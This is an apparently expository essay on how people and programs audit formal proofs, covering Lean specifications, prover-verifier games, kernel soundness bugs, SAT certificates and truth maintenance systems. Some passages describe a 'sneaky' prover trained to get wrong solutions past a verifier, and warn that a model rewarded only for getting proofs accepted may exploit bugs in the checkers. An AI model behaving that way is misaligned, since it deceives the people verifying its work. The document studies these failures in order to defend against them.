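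An experiment could directly measure how well people read formal logic by planting errors in Lean statements and counting how many of the errors readers find. Recent user studies with Lean have measured other things. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), for example, analyses over 80 hours of recordings of people formalizing proofs with and without AI, and grades what they wrote.

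### Solutions written by language models

Training can also change how easy a model's text is to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using GPT-4-family models and grade-school word problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

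OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower on the heavily trained model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones people most need to check.

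Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns from labelled examples to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
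3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The ideal result is complete and sound. Complete means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Sound means that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the game that real models only approximate, where a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They prove that this version has an equilibrium with the verifier moving first exactly when both properties can hold.

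By the last round, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the original model's, and the model solved more problems than it had at the start. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read.

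The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, a father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. An early sneaky solution makes an obvious mistake in the last multiplication. A later one multiplies by five twice, instead of by three and then five, and gets 75 instead of 45, although its arithmetic is correct. People seemed to find the later flaws harder to spot, but this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

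It's unclear how far this applies to formal proofs, because judging arithmetic in 45 seconds is very different from auditing a Lean development, where the kernel already checks the steps. But a model trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs gets the same kind of reward as the model whose solutions became unreadable, so we should expect its proofs to be valid but hard to learn from. The game requires correct answers for training, which the kernel could supply for formal proofs.

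A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes avoiding the legibility tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, called a translator, to turn the first model's solutions into a form that weaker systems can check. Kirchner and colleagues had found that what helps a small verifier also helps people, but researchers would have to test that again for the translator.

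### Following a derivation

A derivation can be hard to follow even when each line is easy. Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied how hard people find the justifications behind the conclusions of ontologies, the collections of definitions and rules that systems like the hospital's program reason from. One of their examples is about films. Here is a version for the hospital, where "has a side effect" describes what a drug does to people:

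1. Anything whose side effects are all mild is a safe drug.
2. Every safe drug is a drug.
3. Anything that has a side effect is a drug.
4. No patient is a drug.

It follows that there are no patients. Any patient with a side effect would be a drug by premise 3. Any patient without side effects would also be a drug by premises 1 and 2, because all of a patient's side effects are mild if there are none. Both cases contradict premise 4.

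This justification has four premises, only one more than the amoxicillin example, but it is far harder to follow, and a reader may well conclude that the program has a bug. The difficulty comes from a "for every" statement that is true because there is nothing it applies to. The number of premises is therefore a poor measure of how hard a trace will be for a person to follow.

Written proofs also require readers to connect the lines. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reviews evidence that undergraduates often fail to do this. In one study, students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument. Some accepted arguments that proved only the converse of the claim. Eye-tracking showed that undergraduates looked more at the algebra than mathematicians did, and less at the surrounding words, where the logic often is. Mathematicians moved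 their eyes between lines more often, apparently to work out how the lines depended on each other.

### Which aids help

Changing the notation has helped less than people expect. Siu and colleagues showed their specifications as raw formulas, as indented English and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats. Fixing one misleading word may help more. Greenman and colleagues found that students misunderstood an operator called `after`, and found evidence that renaming it `next_state` helped. Hiding the formulas introduces the risk of a wrong translation. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' ordinary written proofs by translating them into Lean. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

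Examples seem a more promising aid, since a single losing plan is enough to show that a specification is bad. Siu's laboratory tested this in a follow-up with 55 people and only two answers, valid or invalid. Before answering "valid", some participants had to draw three plans that met the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that met it and lost. For one group, a program also rejected plans that broke the specification. The results, leaving out the eight people who gave up, were:

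| Condition | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. One reason may be that three winning plans don't show that every plan wins. Participants who wrongly approved a bad specification had often drawn correct winning plans. Drawing them may even have kept participants' attention on the cases that work.

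Breaking up proofs has had mixed results. Hodds and colleagues cite an experiment with structured proofs, which give the main ideas first and the details at lower levels. Students who read them summarized the key ideas better but did slightly, though not significantly, worse on other questions. Students retained less from computer presentations with highlighting and recorded explanations than from plain text, perhaps because the explanations saved them the work of finding their own.

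Tools for auditing Lean statements also divide the work, so that a person confirms one statement at a time. The dashboard in *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for economics and computation, shows the paper's statement, the Lean statement and a model's translation of the Lean back into ordinary language side by side. This may help a reader catch one of the faults the project reports, a Lean theorem that assumes what it should prove. But as with Prove2Me's confirmations, nobody has yet measured how many more faults people find with it.

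Training has the clearest benefit. Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to about 20 minutes of training or to reading about the history of right-angled triangles. The training taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines and what they already knew, instead of paraphrasing it or just saying they understood it. Both groups then read a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, commented on each line, and took a test on the proof while they could still see it.

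On average, the trained students gave 11.5 real explanations and the others gave 5.8. The trained group also scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on the test, a large effect for 20 minutes of training. In a second experiment, eye-tracking showed that trained students moved their gaze around the proof more, as mathematicians do. A third experiment used a 15-minute version of the training in an ordinary lecture, and the benefit was still there 20 days later. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in an experiment with 92 calculus learners, where writing explanations and getting feedback from a language model improved the quality of learners' explanations on unfamiliar problems.

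The students who spent longer on the proof also did better on Hodds and colleagues' test, though this may be because keener students read for longer. This result and the follow-up on specifications suggest that extra time helps only if people use it to work out how the lines connect.

Finding a fault in a bad specification is a different task from understanding a correct proof, and no one has tested whether self-explanation training helps with it. Auditors may need training that teaches them to be more suspicious. Siu and colleagues point to quality assurance, auditing and law, where people learn to look for ways that rules get broken. One participant in the follow-up took this approach without being prompted, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the specification would allow it.

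## Checking the steps by machine

Readers' mistakes don't affect whether the steps of a formal proof are valid, since a program checks every step. The person's job is to set up that check properly. For a colleague's proof, the check marks in Lean's editor and a list of axioms are usually enough. An AI-generated proof calls for more, partly because a model trained to get proofs accepted may have learned to exploit faults in the checker. The strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* goes roughly like this:

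1. Write the statement in a separate file, the target, and keep it where the proof's author can't change it.
2. Build the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which its code can't reach the rest of the computer. The build runs the tactics and produces the proof terms.
3. Export the derivation, meaning the proof terms and everything they depend on, to a data file. The remaining steps use only this file and the target, so none of the author's code runs again.
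4. Replay the file through the kernel. The kernel takes one definition or theorem at a time, and a proof can use only what the kernel has already accepted.
5. List the axioms behind the theorem. Lean's three standard ones are fine. An axiom called `sorryAx` means that a step somewhere is unfinished, so the auditor rejects the proof. Any other axiom is an extra assumption that the auditor has to judge.
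6. Compare the statement that the kernel accepted, including its definitions, with the target.
7. Run the file through an independent checker too. One option is nanoda, a separate project in the programming language Rust.

Lean's comparator automates most of these steps, which catch different problems. If a submission changes `IsEven` so that it holds for every number, the kernel accepts the proof and the list of axioms looks normal, but the comparison with the target fails. If a lemma deep in the library has a gap, the statement still matches the target, and the problem shows up only in the list of axioms.

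The list of axioms has to come from a reliable source. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that Lean's ordinary command for listing axioms is user-interface code and may have bugs. He proposed that the checker work out the axioms without that command.

Some proofs also use compiled code to save time on a calculation, and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the calculation. Lean calls this native evaluation. External checkers can't confirm the answer because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Since version 4.29, Lean's built-in tactics have recorded each of these calculations as a separate axiom, so an auditor can at least see how many there are.

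### Trusting one small program

This approach follows the de Bruijn criterion, which the logician Henk Barendregt named after the creator of Automath. Under this criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, separate program can check. People then need to trust only the small program, however complicated the system that found the proof. This matters for language models because nobody can establish that a model's proofs are valid by reading its billions of parameters. HOL Light, the proof assistant in which Hales's team did most of its work on the Kepler conjecture, has a kernel of about 400 lines, which a careful person can read.

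Checking a proof also takes much less computation than finding one. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each step, a program that tried every sequence would have 10²⁰ sequences to test, while a checker has only 20 steps to verify. Good search methods skip most of the wrong sequences, but they still spend much of their computation on failed attempts, which the checker doesn't have to process.

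The comparison assumes that each step is easy to check, which isn't guaranteed. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same thing, and even a short proof can require an enormous computation. In practice, proof authors avoid such steps because they have to wait for the kernel too.

### What remains to be trusted

Even after the full procedure, an auditor relies on the logic, the checkers' code, the compiler and hardware used to run them, and the sandbox. The target also has to match what its author meant, which no checker can establish.

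The worry about Lean's logic is that its rules might contradict each other or prove something false about numbers. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that the rules are consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes too large for the usual operations to reach from smaller ones.

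A consistent logic can still prove false statements, as Bresolin and Mamino explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If ZFC is consistent, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" gives a system that is also consistent but has a false axiom. They therefore prove something stronger than consistency. Lean's logic proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when the extended set theory does. So a mathematician who accepts that set theory should also accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, provided that the kernel applies the rules correctly. The result doesn't cover statements about all functions on the real numbers. Still, a large formal proof is unlikely to go wrong because of Lean's logic.

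The compiler is harder to rule out as a source of error. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, and leave no sign in the source code. Ordinary bugs in supporting software are more likely than a back door. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) says that Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. A hardware fault would let a bad proof through only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance, and running the check again on a different kind of machine makes that a minor concern.

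### Lean4Lean

The checker's own code deserves the most attention, and one way to examine it is to prove things about it. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes a complete second checker for Lean, itself a Lean program. It reads a compiled project, sorts the definitions so that each comes after those it depends on, and checks them all. It leaves out native evaluation. Carneiro compared its speed with that of the official kernel, using a single thread on a laptop processor:

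| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own code | 37.0 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 1.40 |
| Mathlib with both of the above | 44.5 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 1.32 |

So anyone with a laptop can recheck the whole of Mathlib in an hour, with either program.

Carneiro also precisely defined the rules of Lean's logic and began proving that the checker follows them. He has proved this for the main functions. For example, when the checker reports that two expressions are equal, they are equal under the rules. The proof doesn't yet cover inductive types (types such as the natural numbers, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members) or the function that adds a newly checked theorem to the accepted ones. Every kernel needs that function, so Lean4Lean isn't a fully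 verified kernel yet.

The verification also needs properties of the rules that Carneiro thought he had proved in 2019. A lemma in that proof was wrong, so these properties are conjectures again, though he still believes them. The argument that Lean's logic is consistent does not have to rely on them, but in a talk also titled *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) noted that nobody had yet formalized that argument either. A proof inside Lean would need extra assumptions, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system like Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

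The work has already exposed a soundness error, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Carneiro tried to prove that one of the kernel's shortcuts was safe and couldn't. The kernel relied on a stored summary of each expression, and the summary could be wrong for extremely deep expressions. He worked backward from the failed proof to an actual contradiction. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the error, because nobody writes expressions that deep. The developers fixed it, but Carneiro thinks the fix partly hides the problem, and his verification still relies on an assumption about that code that he can't prove.

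MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, has worked in the opposite order. Its team has proved more about its checker, including that it accepts everything the rules allow, but according to Carneiro the checker can't yet handle Rocq's standard library.

### The soundness errors of 2026

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness error in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Lean 4's kernel has extra features for speed, and some errors came in with them. In the summer of 2026 people began using AI models to look for more, and Lean's developers fixed five in under two months:

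| Fixed in the release of | Found by | What protected a careful auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Isolation: the comparator was not vulnerable |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
| 14 September | The same | Probably Lean4Lean; nanoda had the same error |
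| 14 September | The same | Any checker that doesn't run on Lean's runtime |

The error described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to fake a result, so the error gave attackers little new. The next error was more serious. It let the kernel accept Kumar's supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that a simple procedure brings every whole number down to 1, even though the disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days after Kumar published. The developers had a fix within an hour.

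This error survived the export, so the official kernel could still accept an invalid proof when the comparator ran it. nanoda didn't have this error, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that it had an unrelated one at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

This limits how much a second checker adds. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it fails when someone knows an error in each checker and builds a proof that exploits both. A system rewarded only for getting proofs accepted could end up doing the same. An auditor of AI-generated proofs should therefore use more than two checkers and prefer ones that share little code or design. Lean4Lean follows the official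 kernel's algorithm closely, so it usually shares its errors. In one September case, though, nanoda shared the kernel's error and Lean4Lean apparently didn't.

These errors give little reason to doubt existing libraries. The September ones, for instance, all required deliberately constructed input that ordinary source code doesn't produce. But the errors do mean that an audit report should name the checkers and their versions, and that auditors should keep the exported proof so they can check it again after a fix. Lean's developers have also added safeguards. The kernel now checks some rules that it generates and used to accept without checking.

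### Logic solvers and their certificates

A logic solver takes a list of constraints on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. The first answer is easy to check, but the second might be the result of a bug in the solver. The certificate is the only record of the solver's reasoning.

A small problem shows what the certificate contains. Color the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that a + b = c never holds with all three numbers the same color, where a and b may be equal. No such coloring exists, and a certificate can prove this in two lines:

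```
1 is not red
contradiction
```

To check the first line, the checker assumes that 1 is red. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Now 1 and 4 are both red, so 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4) and 5 must be blue (1 + 4 = 5). But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue and 2 + 3 = 5, so 1 can't be red and the checker accepts the line. For the second line, it starts with 1 blue and reaches the same contradiction with the colors swapped. The checker doesn't have to search, because the certificate lists the claims to test in order.

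Real certificates work in much the same way but are much longer. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used the equation a² + b² = c² instead. They found that two colors suffice for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The solver ran for about two days on 800 processor cores, and the certificate was almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which anyone can rebuild the full one.

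Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) proves that the whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be colored with five colors so that no solution to a + b = c is all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 161. Its certificate is two petabytes, about ten times the size of the earlier one and roughly 100 million times the size of OpenAI's ten-proofs files.

Checking a certificate can take as long as the solver's search, or longer, because the certificate records much of that search. But the checker is a simpler program to trust than the solver. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2017), Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues added hints to each line that identify which earlier constraints to use. A checker that follows these hints can be simple enough for people to prove it correct, and Heule used one of these formally verified checkers for the two-petabyte certificate. With *cake_lpr*,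 Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021) extended the proof of correctness down to the machine code, so people no longer have to trust the compiler.

A certificate shows only that the constraints can't all hold. Somebody still has to check that the constraints describe the original problem, because the 200-terabyte certificate wouldn't reveal an error there. *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2019) makes this check for the Pythagorean triples. It states the problem in Rocq and proves that the constraints match it, so a person only has to read the statement.

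### Is a checked but unread proof knowledge?

Philosophers began arguing about whether people can audit proofs that rely on computers after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest counterexample would contain one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of the arrangements could occur in such a counterexample, which no person could repeat.

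Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can go through it and see that it holds. Nobody can do this with the four-color proof, so belief in it rests partly on a computer experiment. He imagined Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues start accepting "Simon says" as a justification when his proofs are too long to read. Tymoczko thought computers deserve more trust than Simon, but that accepting their results is a similar appeal to authority.

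In the same year, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more practical objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result elsewhere. Formal verifications of software are too long and dull for people to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". No community would read those lines, so the three saw little reason to trust the proof.

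Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability was never part of what makes something a proof. People survey a proof to check it, so a new way of checking doesn't require a new concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that ordinary mathematics is already partly empirical, because someone who works through a long calculation by hand also relies on having made no slips, which is a fact about the world.

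Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) compares relying on computers with relying on testimony. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true know it because others told them. Burge holds that we are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source tells us unless we have a reason for doubt, and that this can extend to computers. A kernel may be closer to a scientific instrument, since people can test it on proofs they already know to be valid or invalid. Either way, nobody would know much mathematics if knowledge required checking everything personally.

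Human checking also has a worse record than the objections assume. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The referees of Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture worked for four years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, who published a simpler proof of the four-color theorem in 1997, wrote that as far as they knew nobody had fully verified even the hand-checkable half of Appel and Haken's proof. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Rocq in 2005 that covers both halves, so the kernel now checks the parts that had left some people unconvinced.

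Tymoczko is right that confidence in a machine-checked proof is partly empirical. The errors of 2026 show that evidence about a kernel can lower confidence in a theorem. But this differs only in degree from confidence in a long human proof, and machine checking is the more reliable way to establish validity. His Simon is a fair warning about an AI system that announces a theorem without a proof, but Simon's authority no longer matters once he has to submit a formal proof to checkers that other people wrote.

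The objection from De Millo and his colleagues is also much weaker when applied to the steps. The social process they described still happens, but people now apply it to the checker. They read its code, write competing checkers, try to break it and publish what they find. This scrutiny benefits every proof the checker has accepted. It works only while people keep doing it, so an obscure checker that nobody has tried to break deserves much less trust than Lean's.

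Their point about the other things readers do still holds. People who simplify and reuse a proof find out whether its definitions are sensible and learn methods that work on other problems, and a kernel does neither. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem, mathematicians use it without hesitation, but nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand.

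## Tracing a conclusion back to its premises

A checker can confirm every step of a derivation without showing what the conclusion depends on. Suppose the hospital's program puts a bleeding warning on a patient's record. Her doctor will want to know which entries and rules produced the warning, and whether it would still appear if one of them were wrong. To answer, a system can use a log it kept while reasoning, or work out afterwards which premises the conclusion needs.

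### Asking MYCIN why

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program to help doctors identify infections and choose drugs. One of its rules was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a staining test result), there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN tried the rules that could name one, treating each condition in those rules as a new goal to establish with other rules. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the doctor for it.

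A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY instead of answering its question. In a consultation printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then displays the rule, with the three conditions it has already established and the one it has yet to establish. A second WHY shows that the category would help determine the organism's identity, and displays that rule too. HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its support. Asked how it established the organism's need for oxygen, MYCIN cites a rule, and asked about the staining test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

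Both commands use a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal and lists the rules MYCIN tried, whether each succeeded and, if not, what stopped it. When a rule needs a new goal, MYCIN adds that goal below the current one. It answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. Because the tree includes failed rules, MYCIN can also explain why it did *not* reach some conclusion, which is often what a sceptical doctor wants to know.

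Such a trace can expose a doubtful inference. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a consultation in which the doctor answers that the patient is not a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. MYCIN infers from this that the patient's immune system isn't suppressed, and then that the patient has not received steroids. It treats both inferences as certain and never asks about steroids. A doctor who types the right question afterwards can see the rule and the answer that led to the conclusion about steroids, and can check the drug chart.

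### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey found the limits of these traces when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base omitted this reason because MYCIN could apply the rule without it. A doctor needs the reason to decide whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception.

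The order of MYCIN's questions also had either a hidden reason or none. MYCIN considered whether an infection was meningitis before whether it was bacterial because the rule's author had listed the conditions in that order, presumably on purpose. But it tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

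Asking the experts to fill in the reasons only partly solves this. Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly that they clearly weren't reciting steps they had consciously taken. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such explanations design rationales written after the fact. They help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct, so an auditor who finds a reason attached to a rule has to check the reason too.

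A program can carry out steps without containing the reasons for them. William Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example was a program that gives advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is only slightly higher than its helpful one. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, the program's trace shows that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to several lists. Most of this is record keeping, and the trace never states plainly that the program is lowering the dose.

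In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked three kinds of questions about the adviser: how it had calculated something, why that was a reasonable thing to do, and what its own questions meant. A trace answers only the "how" questions. To answer the "why" questions as well, Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, had a program write the adviser from more basic knowledge and keep a record of how it did so. It went roughly like this:

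1. People supply a model of causes. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart sets the beat, which can be fatal.
2. They also supply general principles, such as "if a finding worsens a dangerous effect of the drug, and the patient has that finding, reduce the dose".
3. The program matches the principle against the model. It finds two matches, high calcium and low potassium, and writes a specific check for each.
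4. When a doctor asks why the adviser wants the calcium level, the system cites the causes and the principle that led to the check.

XPLAIN extends the trace back to the causal model, but a person still had to enter that model. If it contains a false cause, XPLAIN will produce a clear, well-organized justification for the wrong dose.

### Changing one premise

MYCIN's tree records one consultation. A doctor who withdraws an entry needs to know what else has to change. Here is a small rule base for a patient called Ana:

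1. Ana takes warfarin.
2. Warfarin is an anticoagulant.
3. Ana takes ibuprofen.
4. Anyone who takes an anticoagulant and ibuprofen has a raised bleeding risk.
5. Ana has a stomach ulcer.
6. Anyone with a stomach ulcer has a raised bleeding risk.
7. Anyone with a raised bleeding risk gets a warning.
8. Ibuprofen is a painkiller.

The program concludes that Ana gets a warning. This conclusion has two justifications, {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} and {5, 6, 7}, and neither includes premise 8.

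Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) handles changes by storing a reason with each derived belief, namely the beliefs that the program used in that one step. "Ana has a raised bleeding risk" has two reasons, one through the drugs and one through the ulcer. Each belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons currently holds, and "out" otherwise. If Ana stops taking warfarin, and the ulcer later turns out to belong to another patient's file, the beliefs change as follows:

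| Belief | At first | Without premise 1 | Without premises 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes an anticoagulant | in | out | out |
| Ana has a raised bleeding risk | in | in | out |
| Ana gets a warning | in | in | out |

The system has to reject circular support. Suppose somebody adds the rule that anyone with a warning has a raised bleeding risk. After both withdrawals, the warning and the risk could each support the other, and a program that didn't check for this would keep both. Doyle's system accepts a reason only if its support leads back to premises without going in a circle.

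"Out" means only that the system has no reason to accept a statement, not that it treats the statement as false. A conclusion can depend on a statement being out. If rule 7 ended with "unless her doctor has waived it", the warning would depend partly on the absence of a waiver, and adding one would remove the warning even though nobody had withdrawn anything. A complete trace of such a conclusion has to include the statements that must be out for it to hold.

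### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system maintains one set of beliefs at a time and has to revise it whenever the premises change. Johan de Kleer wanted to compare alternatives that contradict each other. One of his programs looked for faults in electronic circuits by first assuming that every component works. When a prediction and a measurement disagree, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false, so the program has to track exactly which components the prediction relied on.

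In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) therefore labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If premises 1, 3 and 5 about Ana are assumptions and the other five are settled, the label of "Ana gets a warning" contains two sets, {1, 3} and {5}. If the doctor withdraws premise 1, the warning stays because the remaining assumptions, 3 and 5, include the set {5}. If she also withdraws 5, the warning goes because only 3 remains, which includes neither set. The system only has to compare sets, without repeating any reasoning.

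It computes the labels by combining those of earlier beliefs. De Kleer's example has five assumptions, A to E, where A, B and E can't all be true together. He calls a contradictory set like {A, B, E} a "nogood". Suppose that:

```
x + y = 1   holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}
x = 1       holds under {A, C} or {D, E}
```

Together the two equations imply y = 0. Combining one set from each line in every possible way gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system drops {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough. So y = 0 holds under either {A, B, C} or {B, C, D, E}.

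A label leaves out the steps, which de Kleer's system stores separately. It also shows only what the user chose to treat as an assumption. If premise 2 about warfarin were wrong, Ana's label would not show the error, because we had declared that premise settled.

### Finding the premises afterwards

Programs that reason about ontologies often keep no record of this kind, since recording every step would slow them down and their methods are too complicated for a readable trace. But a user can still recover a justification with nothing more than a program that answers whether a conclusion follows from given premises:

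1. Start with all the premises.
2. Take one out and ask whether the conclusion still follows.
3. If it does, leave that premise out for good. If it doesn't, put it back.
4. Repeat for each premise. Whatever is left is a justification.

If Ana's premises are tested in order, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be removed, because the warning still follows from the ulcer premises. It no longer follows if 5, 6 or 7 is removed, so those are kept. Premise 8 can be removed, which leaves {5, 6, 7}. In the opposite order, the ulcer premises are removed early and the result is {1, 2, 3, 4, 7}. So a justification is smallest only in the sense that none of its premises can be removed, and another may have fewer. Franz Baader and colleagues showed in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2007) that finding the one with the fewest premises is computationally hard even in quite simple logics.

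The procedure checks each premise only once. This is enough because the set only shrinks, and if the conclusion doesn't follow from a set without premise 5, it can't follow from any subset of that set. This no longer holds with "unless" rules, because removing a premise can create new conclusions.

Finding *all* justifications takes more work. Aditya Kalyanpur and colleagues adapted Raymond Reiter's method for diagnosing faulty devices to do this. Any justification other than {5, 6, 7} must lack at least one of these three premises. So we remove 5 from the full list and run the procedure again, which finds {1, 2, 3, 4, 7}. Removing 6 instead finds the same set, and removing 7 ends the warning. We then do the same with the premises in the new justification. With either 5 or 6 already gone, removing any one of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 7 ends the warning. No further removals need checking, which proves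 that there are exactly two justifications.

This helps people find the source of errors in real ontologies. Baader and colleagues give an example from SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 350,000 statements, which classified the amputation of a finger as a kind of amputation of an arm. Nobody would find the statements responsible for this error by reading through the whole terminology.

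Removing one premise at a time would take 350,000 tests. Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík reported in *Concurrent Classification of EL Ontologies* (2011) that their reasoner could work out every class relationship in SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds. At five seconds per test, the procedure would take 20 days. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm removes premises in large blocks and searches within a block only when it contains a necessary premise. For k necessary premises out of n, it needs at most about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. With k = 10, that is 322 tests, which would take less than half an hour. Programs can shorten this further by first discarding statements that cannot affect the conclusion.

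Finding one justification for a conclusion is practical even in a very large rule base. The justification is usually short enough to read, though premises that are easy to understand individually can be hard to combine.

### A million justifications

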